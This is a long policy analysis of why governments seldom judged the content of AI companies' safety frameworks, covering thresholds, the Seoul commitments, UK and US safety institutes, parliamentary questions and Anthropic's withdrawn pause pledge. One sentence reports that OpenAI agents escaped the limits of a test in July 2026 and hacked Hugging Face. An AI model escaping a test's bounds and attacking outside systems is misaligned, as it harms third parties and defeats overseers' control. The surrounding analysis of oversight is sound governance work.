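# Why governments rarely evaluated the substance of AI companies' safety frameworks

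## What safety frameworks are and what evaluating one would involve

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. "Severe" here means harm on the scale of a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

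Governments asked for safety frameworks and praised companies for publishing them, but officials seldom said in public whether the contents were good enough. The reasons are easier to understand once you know what the frameworks contain and how much work it would have taken to judge them.

### What a framework contains

In most frameworks, the company makes an if-then promise that if a model proves capable of something dangerous, certain safeguards will be in place before the company goes further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal version that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. The company first works out how a model could lead to harm. It then states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Next it picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards,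 and shows why meeting that standard whenever the sign appears would keep the remaining risk under the stated limit. Real frameworks are looser, but they have recognizable parts.

One part of a framework is its list of risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common entries were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The other entries varied. Meta's list covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also included harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend).

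For each risk, the company usually sets a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards even during its development.

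Companies test models for dangerous capabilities using methods such as expert question sets and trials that measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task. Because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, seven of the twelve companies also said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities. Most safeguards either protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or limit what users can get the model to do. Eight of the companies gave conditions under which they would halt development.

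Finally, the company itself normally decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based that conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments.

### What companies promised in Seoul

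Much of this structure also appears in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, has eight numbered commitments. Most concern managing risk. Signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed one. "In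 the extreme", they would not develop or deploy the model at all. The other commitments concern internal accountability and openness toward outsiders.

The text qualifies every role it gives governments. Companies should consider the results of government tests, take their home governments' input on thresholds, and share with them the details that they cannot publish, but each only "as appropriate". The eighth commitment is to explain "how, if at all" outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing a framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it. The text does not make anyone responsible for reading the finished frameworks and judging them.

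The commitments leave room for private government involvement. According to a UK government press release from the time, companies would take input from their home governments when defining thresholds, before releasing the frameworks. An official could therefore have criticized a draft without leaving a public record, which makes it harder to infer from the lack of public criticism that governments did not evaluate the frameworks.

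### Four levels of attention

Officials can check a company's safety framework in four ways. In an existence check, they establish only whether the company has published one. In a coverage check, they look at whether the framework addresses each required topic. In an adequacy review, they judge whether risk would stay acceptably low if the company kept every promise in the framework. In an adherence review, they judge whether the company did what it promised. Here, "content-level review" means any official work that goes beyond the existence check.

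A framework's adequacy is separate from a company's adherence to it, though the two are easily confused. A company can fully comply with a weak framework or violate a strong one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes reviews of whether a company complies with its framework from reviews of whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, is adequate for the risks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) likewise has separate categories of criteria for effectiveness, adherence and assurance.

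### One clause at each level

The four levels differ most in what the reviewer needs, as a single clause can show. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 contains a threshold for the automation of AI research. A model can cross it either by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or through "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic had seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

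A footnote gives the arithmetic. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

This is precise by the standards of the genre, but only after a revision. According to the change log published by Anthropic (2026), readers of an earlier version could take the clause to mean either a doubling of progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly calculates how much these differ. More computing power also drives progress, so doubling the overall rate through better algorithms alone would require algorithmic gains to come perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding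 those gains, the speedup in labor has to be the square of that, or four- to ninefold. If the company's researchers became twice as productive, it would therefore reach the threshold under the second reading but remain far from it under the first.

Checking that a framework exists does not assess any of this. Anthropic's policy is on its website with a version number and a date, which an official can confirm in a minute.

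For a coverage check, the official needs a list of required topics. There are now two such lists, one in SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety frameworks, and one in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, and Anthropic's clause clearly does that. The Code is a little harder to apply because it requires risk tiers to be "measurable". Anthropic's clause includes a number, but it also depends on what the company expects and on what is plausible, so the official may need some judgment to decide whether it meets that requirement.

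An adequacy review requires a standard of acceptable risk and the technical knowledge to apply it. The reviewer would have to judge whether a doubling is the right threshold or comes too late. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. The reviewer would then assess the measures Anthropic plans at this threshold, which include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, regular checks on the models' alignment, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

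A reviewer would also have to decide whether those would be enough. In the same table, Anthropic lists what it thinks the whole industry should do at this point. Developers should make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not do much more harm by misusing or stealing the model, that insiders could not either, and that the model is unlikely to cause catastrophe on its own. Anthropic declines to commit to that list unilaterally because it argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. A reviewer who used the industry list as the standard would have to mark the framework down, while one who accepted Anthropic's reasoning might pass it. The choice between them is partly political, so expertise in machine learning does not settle it.

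Expertise does matter for judging the evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative. It also thought the argument left out the danger of a substantial speedup before full automation. An official with only a checklist would probably have passed the report despite these flaws.

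An adherence review also requires inside information, because outsiders cannot tell how fast unreleased models are improving or whether the promised logs exist. METR learned something about the speed of improvement in the fall of 2026 because Anthropic gave it access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received: training metrics, computing power figures, test scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with staff.

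That access mattered because the private version of Anthropic's report was less certain than the public one, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts. The public version, from August, had put the speedup from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

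Inside information did not make the answer obvious. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic had said in a stock market filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. The words "or expect" mattered because Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

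Some adherence questions concern routine details, such as whether tests were finished on time. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Nobody could have learned that from reading the policy. About once a year, the company now commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether the results were any good.

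### Seven explanations and their tests

Five proposed explanations for why governments rarely reviewed the content of safety frameworks are worth testing: limited expertise, narrow mandates, summit diplomacy, reluctance to endorse company texts, and the vagueness of the texts. Two other explanations should be tested too, because they would lead to much the same lack of review. Officials may have preferred testing models to reading policies, which would be natural for the safety institutes, the government bodies set up to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Or governments may not have wanted to burden the industry.

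| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thin expertise: governments had too few people who could judge the documents. | Reviews begin after an office hires specialists. | An institute with many specialists still publishes no reviews. |
| Narrow mandates: no official body had the task of judging frameworks or the power to demand evidence. | Reviews begin soon after a law assigns the task. | A body with the task and the powers stays silent. |
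| Summit diplomacy: hosts needed companies and other governments to sign, and criticism might have driven them off. | Hosts celebrate the number of signatories and avoid comparing their frameworks. | The silence is just as complete where no summit is at stake. |
| Reluctance to endorse: a government that approved a framework would share the blame if the company later caused harm. | Officials comment in private, or state that their work is not an approval. | Officials publicly approve individual frameworks. |
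| Vagueness: the texts were too loose for anyone to judge. | Outside experts with the same texts cannot reach firm verdicts. | Outsiders grade the public texts in detail and broadly agree. |
| Preference for testing: officials thought they would learn more from the models than from the policies. | Institutes put their staff into tests and explain that choice. | Institutes study frameworks closely but do not judge any company's. |
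| Reluctance to burden industry: governments held back to keep companies free to build. | Review shrinks when a government turns against regulation. | Governments that regulate AI heavily are equally silent. |

Governments often hire expert staff and grant legal powers at the same time, so when a body gains both and then starts reviewing frameworks, we learn little about which one had been missing. Bodies with only expertise or only a legal mandate are more informative.

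Stelling and colleagues found commitments so loose that outsiders could hardly judge whether a planned response was adequate or whether a company had kept its word. This supports the explanation that governments didn't evaluate the frameworks because they were too vague. But a reviewer can always report that a document is too vague to assess, so vagueness explains why governments gave no verdict better than it explains why they said nothing.

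## What officials did with the documents, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, officials working with the voluntary commitments said very little in public about any individual company's framework, and did not publicly call any of them too vague to judge. They asked for the documents, advised companies on how to write them, and answered questions about them in general terms. Reviews under the EU AI Act and SB 53 are a separate matter because those laws created duties that the voluntary pledges did not.

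Most of the evidence comes from the UK, which asked for the documents early and set up the first safety institute. Its ministers also routinely answer written questions from members of Parliament, which leaves a record.

### The British request of October 2023

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to outline their safety policies before the UK's summit at Bletchley Park that November. The request covered nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023). The one closest to a safety framework was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which risks it will watch for and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. The other eight included testing models, protecting their weights, labeling AI-generated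 content and auditing training data.

On October 27 officials put the answers online in a table that gave each company's name and a link. The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Officials added no comments, and the table doesn't show whether each company had addressed all nine areas. The UK government's press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, left out Inflection. In it, Donelan welcomed the publication of the policies, saying that openness builds public trust.

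Officials checked only whether the documents existed, although they had a list they could have used to check what the documents covered. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), published the same day, lists 42 practices in the same nine areas. Seven of the practices concern capability scaling, and some are demanding. A company should set its thresholds in advance, tie specific safeguards to each one, and prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. It should tell the government when that happens, and again before it deploys the model. Thresholds should also be clear enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for the automation of AI research would probably not meet that standard, because METR saw the internal evidence and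 found that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways.

Comparing the seven policies with the 42 practices meant filling in a grid of 294 boxes. This was tedious but not especially difficult, and academics outside government soon scored the policies against the list. Officials had written that they were "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and were setting out the options so that "others" could understand, interpret and compare what the companies had published.

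They also called the list a "potential menu" and thought the companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. A company could therefore leave out an item without doing anything wrong, so even a completed grid could not have shown that a policy fell short.

Reluctance to burden industry is a better explanation than lack of expertise for why officials did not check whether the seven documents covered the 42 practices. Officials who could compile the list could presumably have looked for those practices in seven documents. One section of the list is headed "Pro-Innovation Approach", and elsewhere in the text officials warned against stifling innovation.

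The narrow-mandates explanation also has some support. Officials wrote that regular updates from companies to "relevant government authorities" would make it possible to assess whether risk management was sufficient and to recommend ways of closing the gaps, but they acknowledged that such authorities might not exist yet. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the UK's safety institute only the day before. The press release suggested that the new institute could advance the discussion of safety policies, but did not give it the job of grading them.

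### The conference of November 2024

The institute returned to the subject a year later, when most of the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments still had to write their frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. On November 21 and 22, 2024, the institute and GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) held a conference on frameworks in the San Francisco Bay Area. The conference is the best-documented occasion on which officials could have influenced frameworks before companies published them.

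In its call for submissions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the AI Security Institute invited signatories to present "current or draft safety frameworks (or parts thereof)" and get feedback. It also asked how to validate a threshold for intolerable risk, who should set that threshold, and how to assess whether safeguards are robust, all questions that any adequacy review would have to answer. Another question was what opportunities outsiders had to contribute to the frameworks.

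Attendance was by invitation only, and two replies to freedom-of-information requests show how the organizers chose whom to invite. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response: Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024) states that the main audience was employees of the signatory companies who were working on the commitments. Researchers in related fields, such as risk modeling, were the secondary audience. The institute intended to include few of its own staff.

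The requester asked for more detail. In a second reply, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response: Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), officials said that they had chosen researchers for their record of high-quality work on the conference's topics, preferring those with hands-on experience. They gave a capacity limit of 90 and named more than 40 organizations. They called these "signatories to the commitments", apparently by mistake, since the requester had asked about the researchers. The list included METR, RAND and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the industry. It also included several public bodies: the British and American safety institutes, the EU AI Office, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The reply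 dates from six weeks before the event, so it shows whom the organizers had in mind, not who attended.

At least six public bodies may therefore have had people in the room when companies presented drafts. They could have carried out something like an adequacy review in conversation, without publishing it. But the organizers don't seem to have designed the event for that. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* described it as a chance for companies to take stock and share ideas. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the talks would help companies see "where and how they can bolster their AI safety plans". This implies that the plans had room for improvement, but Kyle did not identify a specific plan or weakness. *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, described the conference as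 a place where developers "can compare their approaches". With few institute staff present, much of the feedback must have come from other companies and from researchers.

The institute did study frameworks in some depth. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, February 2025) summarized what companies, governments and researchers thought at the time about how to write an effective framework. The 38-page paper covers risk assessment, safeguards and governance. The institute presented it as an overview for developers in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), and had by then counted more than 11 published frameworks. The paper gives advice on writing a framework, so it falls outside the four levels, which all involve checking a particular company's text.

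The paper counts against the idea that officials ignored frameworks because they preferred testing models, since someone at the institute had spent a good deal of time on the documents. A remark by Ilott and Leung suggests another reason for the lack of verdicts. They wrote that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. The remark was about models, but an institute that avoids vouching for a model it has tested would probably also avoid vouching for a company's plans.

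### Two international comparisons

Governments also supported two projects that compared companies' practices. Neither produced a verdict on a single company's framework.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the science that the UK launched after the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the UK institute helps run its secretariat. Representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advise on it. Its November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of that year. The update named all 12 and listed the elements that their frameworks commonly share.

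Bengio and colleagues also criticized frameworks as a group. They said companies lacked clear methods for deciding how much risk was acceptable, connecting a model's capabilities to that level of risk, and choosing safeguards to match. In many cases the thresholds were only implicit, and readers had to infer them from the company's commitments. They cited a study of earlier voluntary promises, which found that companies had done best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting model weights.

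The next full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compares the texts more closely. Companies differ in how often they test their models, how much safety margin they leave between the tests and the thresholds, and how far their safeguards go. For example, some would delete a model's weights in the worst case, while others would only pause development.

The update comes closer to reviewing the frameworks' content than anything else governments supported under the voluntary commitments. It checks what the frameworks cover as a group, and its complaint about missing methods is a criticism of their adequacy. But it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments involved, and it makes no policy recommendations. Ministers could therefore fund and circulate the criticism without criticizing any company themselves. The update also weakens the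 explanation that governments had too little expertise, at least for 2025 onward, because they had access to people who could read the documents and find faults in them.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the other project. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. They later asked the OECD to find ways to monitor who was following it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the resulting voluntary reporting scheme, which opened in February 2025. Organizations fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questionnaire originally had 39 questions in seven sections, according to Brookings, an American think tank. The OECD announced the first 19 submissions in *A milestone in international AI transparency*,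 and the first round eventually brought in 25.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that its staff verify that the organization comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that the links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". A company could pass this minimal coverage check by giving an empty answer to every question. The check also covers only questionnaire answers, since the companies' frameworks are separate documents.

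The OECD also states that listing an organization neither endorses it nor certifies that it follows the code. The organization itself attests that its answers are true. The OECD may remove an organization that turns out to have acted inconsistently with its submission, but it does not assign staff to look for violations, so a journalist or a former employee would probably have to reveal one.

OECD analysts Perset and Fialho Esposito examined submissions from 20 organizations for a 2025 report. According to a summary by Bengio and colleagues, most of the organizations combined measurements with expert judgment, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described worked in practice. This finding concerns the content of the submissions, but like the criticisms in the International AI Safety Report, it applies to the group and doesn't show whether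 any one company's controls work.

### Parliament asks about Google

In the spring of 2025 British ministers faced the question of whether Google had kept the Seoul commitments it had signed, which include promises about transparency. Outsiders could mostly answer this themselves. In March Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. In April Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson had not answered when asked whether the British or American safety institute had tested the model. Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini.

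Members of Parliament began to ask what the government was doing. On June 24 one asked whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on July 2 that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that the institute had "ongoing discussions" with all major developers about implementing their frameworks. The website Parallel Parliament reproduces the exchange under *Google: Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

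A second question that day, which Parallel Parliament lists under the same title, was about what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark gave almost the same reply five days later and did not provide an assessment or say that none had been made. A third question, about how the government would help ensure that every signatory honored its commitments, received the same two-sentence reply, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2025) shows.

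In the replies about Google, however, Clark went further than ministers usually did and welcomed the company's latest framework, mentioning its attention to the risk of deceptive AI models and Google's plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. So someone in the department knew what was in the document. The praise counts somewhat against the idea that governments were reluctant to endorse company texts, but it was not a review. Clark did not claim that the framework would keep risk acceptably low, and the question being answered was whether Google had kept its promises.

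In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 without key safety information, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini*. They made the accusation in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, and wanted a specific timeline for safety reports on future models. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the British institute had been among the model's testers. But Google said that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

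PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* presents the case as a clear violation. The missing information is hard to defend, but the late testing is less clearly a violation. The commitments call on companies to assess risks before release, but to consider the results of government tests only "as appropriate". An official adherence review could have determined what Google had committed to do and when. The letter could not, because its signatories were acting as individual legislators and had no power to see Google's internal records.

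When Members of Parliament raised the broader issue in 2026, ministers pointed to other forms of regulation. In April, one member asked about independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that regulators should deal with almost all AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, 2026). In May, Iqbal Mohamed argued in the House of Commons that voluntary commitments were insufficient, and Narayan again began his reply with the existing regulations that apply to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). This position leaves no official to read the safety frameworks, because they mostly concern what a company does before anyone uses a model, and those regulators mostly act afterward.

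In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, put harder questions to Narayan in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly enough before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. To answer properly, the government would have needed to judge both whether the companies' commitments were adequate and whether the companies were keeping them.

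### When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Officials had another chance to evaluate a framework on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic published the third version of its own. GovAI recounts that in the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The third version removed that commitment. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. In a TIME interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone" for it to stop training models.

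The British government had a particular reason to react. When it announced the 2024 conference, it said publicly that the Seoul signatories had agreed to stop developing or deploying any model whose risks they could not sufficiently address. Anthropic was a signatory, so an official could at least have asked whether the new policy still fit the pledge.

No government seems to have commented publicly on the change. In Britain, Narayan gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights the next day. The transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that Shami Chakrabarti, a member of the House of Lords, asked how the UK manages risks at the design and development stage and which regulators could block a dangerous system. Narayan mentioned the rules on automated decisions and said that most other regulators assess compliance after release.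 Before release, the AI Security Institute assesses models and helps developers reduce the risks. Neither of them mentioned the promise that Anthropic had withdrawn the day before, although it concerned the stage before release.

US officials' dispute with Anthropic that winter was about the company's limits on military use of its models. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, did raise concerns about weaker promises. It described a cycle in which weaker promises speed up AI development, which puts pressure on companies to weaken their promises again.

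Vagueness is a weak explanation for this silence, because the old commitment was fairly clear and the company had openly explained that it was dropping it. An official would not have needed much technical expertise to notice the change. Judging whether the framework as a whole had become worse would have been harder, since that depends partly on whether Anthropic's argument against pausing alone holds. But a government could have asked the company to explain itself without settling that argument.

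### What may have happened in private

None of this evidence would reveal confidential feedback. The table gives the level of checking each official act reached in public, and the further work officials could have done in private.

| Official act | Level reached in public | What may have stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| UK request and page of links, October 2023 | Existence check | An internal comparison with the list of practices |
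| UK conference, November 2024 | None | Officials' comments on draft frameworks |
| UK institute's overview of practices, February 2025 | None | Staff notes on individual frameworks |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Coverage check of frameworks as a group, with some criticism of adequacy | Governments' own views of the criticism |
| OECD reporting scheme, since 2025 | Coverage check of questionnaire answers | Supporting documents that the OECD may request |
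| Ministers' answers about Google, July 2025 | Existence check, with praise for some contents | The "ongoing discussions" with Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic's withdrawn commitment, February 2026 | None | Any reaction that officials gave the company directly |

Some of this private work probably took place. Clark's "ongoing discussions" were explicitly about implementing frameworks, and it would be odd if the institute's staff had talked to Google DeepMind about its framework for months without giving an opinion on it. The government also generally keeps such contacts quiet. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan refused to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Officials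 could give the same reasons for keeping quiet about frameworks, especially drafts.

There is also some evidence that private review didn't go very far. No company or official seems to have said publicly that a government commented on a particular draft, although both would have had reasons to. Companies like to mention government testing. When the 60 lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises, its spokesperson pointed to the British institute's checks. A company would have a similar reason to mention that a government had seriously reviewed its framework, and officials under pressure in Parliament would have had a reason to say they had demanded improvements.

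I wouldn't put too much weight on that absence.

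## The powers and staff of government safety institutes

Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the job of judging companies' safety frameworks, and neither can force a company to hand over evidence. But the British institute has several times the money and staff of the American one. Comparing them therefore helps to separate two explanations for the lack of reviews: narrow mandates and limited expertise.

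### The UK institute's remit

The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It gave the institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, advancing basic safety research, and helping companies, governments and researchers exchange information "on a voluntary basis".

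Officials also said that the tests would not aim "to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" and that the institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

Nothing in the document, however, stopped the institute from commenting on a framework. It could adjust its activities within its general mission, and officials expected its tests to cover how well safeguards work and whether a system's cybersecurity is adequate. Companies make promises about both in their frameworks. The institute could therefore probably have published a review of whether a public framework was adequate without a new law. But nobody had told it to, and it had no official standard of acceptable risk to apply.

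*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, starting with "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee thinks the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision. Until it does, any scientist at the institute who judged a framework adequate would have to choose the standard themselves.

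An adherence review was even harder to do because it requires inside information, and the institute has sometimes struggled to get access even to models. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, as Rowe recounts in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name those developers. That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step toward giving it "the power and independence" it needed.

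Two years later, the institute still had no legal power to make companies share models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In their account, the voluntary arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

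It is unclear how much the AI Security Institute learns about what happens inside the companies. On its website, the institute mentions "privileged access to their development approaches". But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the top models. Both could be true if companies explain their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Reviewers checking whether a company followed its framework would need those details, along with records of when the company ran its tests and who could use a model before release.

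When MPs asked about these matters, ministers described the institute as a source of evidence. In February 2026, one MP asked how the government had assessed "the adequacy of current risk modelling for frontier AI systems". Risk modelling is the part of a framework that connects a model's abilities to possible harm, so the MP was close to asking for an adequacy review. Narayan, the AI minister, began his answer by saying that the institute existed to deepen the government's understanding of the risks (Parallel Parliament). In another answer that March, he said that the institute measures models' capabilities and recommends "risk mitigations" to developers (Parallel Parliament). Some of those recommendations may well have concerned matters that frameworks cover.

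No other British body had the job. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but none coordinates AI regulation.

### CAISI's remit

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By November 2026 it was called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the NIST page that sets out its tasks.

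According to that page, the center helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes "voluntary agreements" with developers, and tests models for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with foreign ones and looks for hidden vulnerabilities in US adversaries' systems. NIST does not list reviewing company frameworks among these tasks or mention approving models.

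CAISI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which would make it awkward for CAISI to publicly criticize an American company's framework. A foreign regulator could cite the criticism as a reason to regulate that company.

CAISI's agreements with companies concern access to models. In May 2026 it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they had recently renegotiated. SecureWorld reports that developers sometimes provide versions with weaker safeguards so that CAISI can see what the underlying model can do. But the center has no permanent legal standing, and the companies take part voluntarily.

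CAISI also has little say over what the rest of the government does, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on the Anthropic model's technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested it a few days before it went offline. But the tests apparently had little effect on the outcome, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over.

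The administration may also have limited what CAISI can say in public. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the center to stop publishing its test findings (U.S. Senate, 2026). NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, so any such order may have been temporary or limited to certain models. Still, an office that may not be free to publish its own measurements is unlikely to publish criticism of a company's policy.

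### Staff, pay and budgets

The institutes had little authority in common, but very different resources.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Over 30 in May 2024; over 100 in 2026 | No published count; total staff less than a third of the UK institute's in July 2026 |
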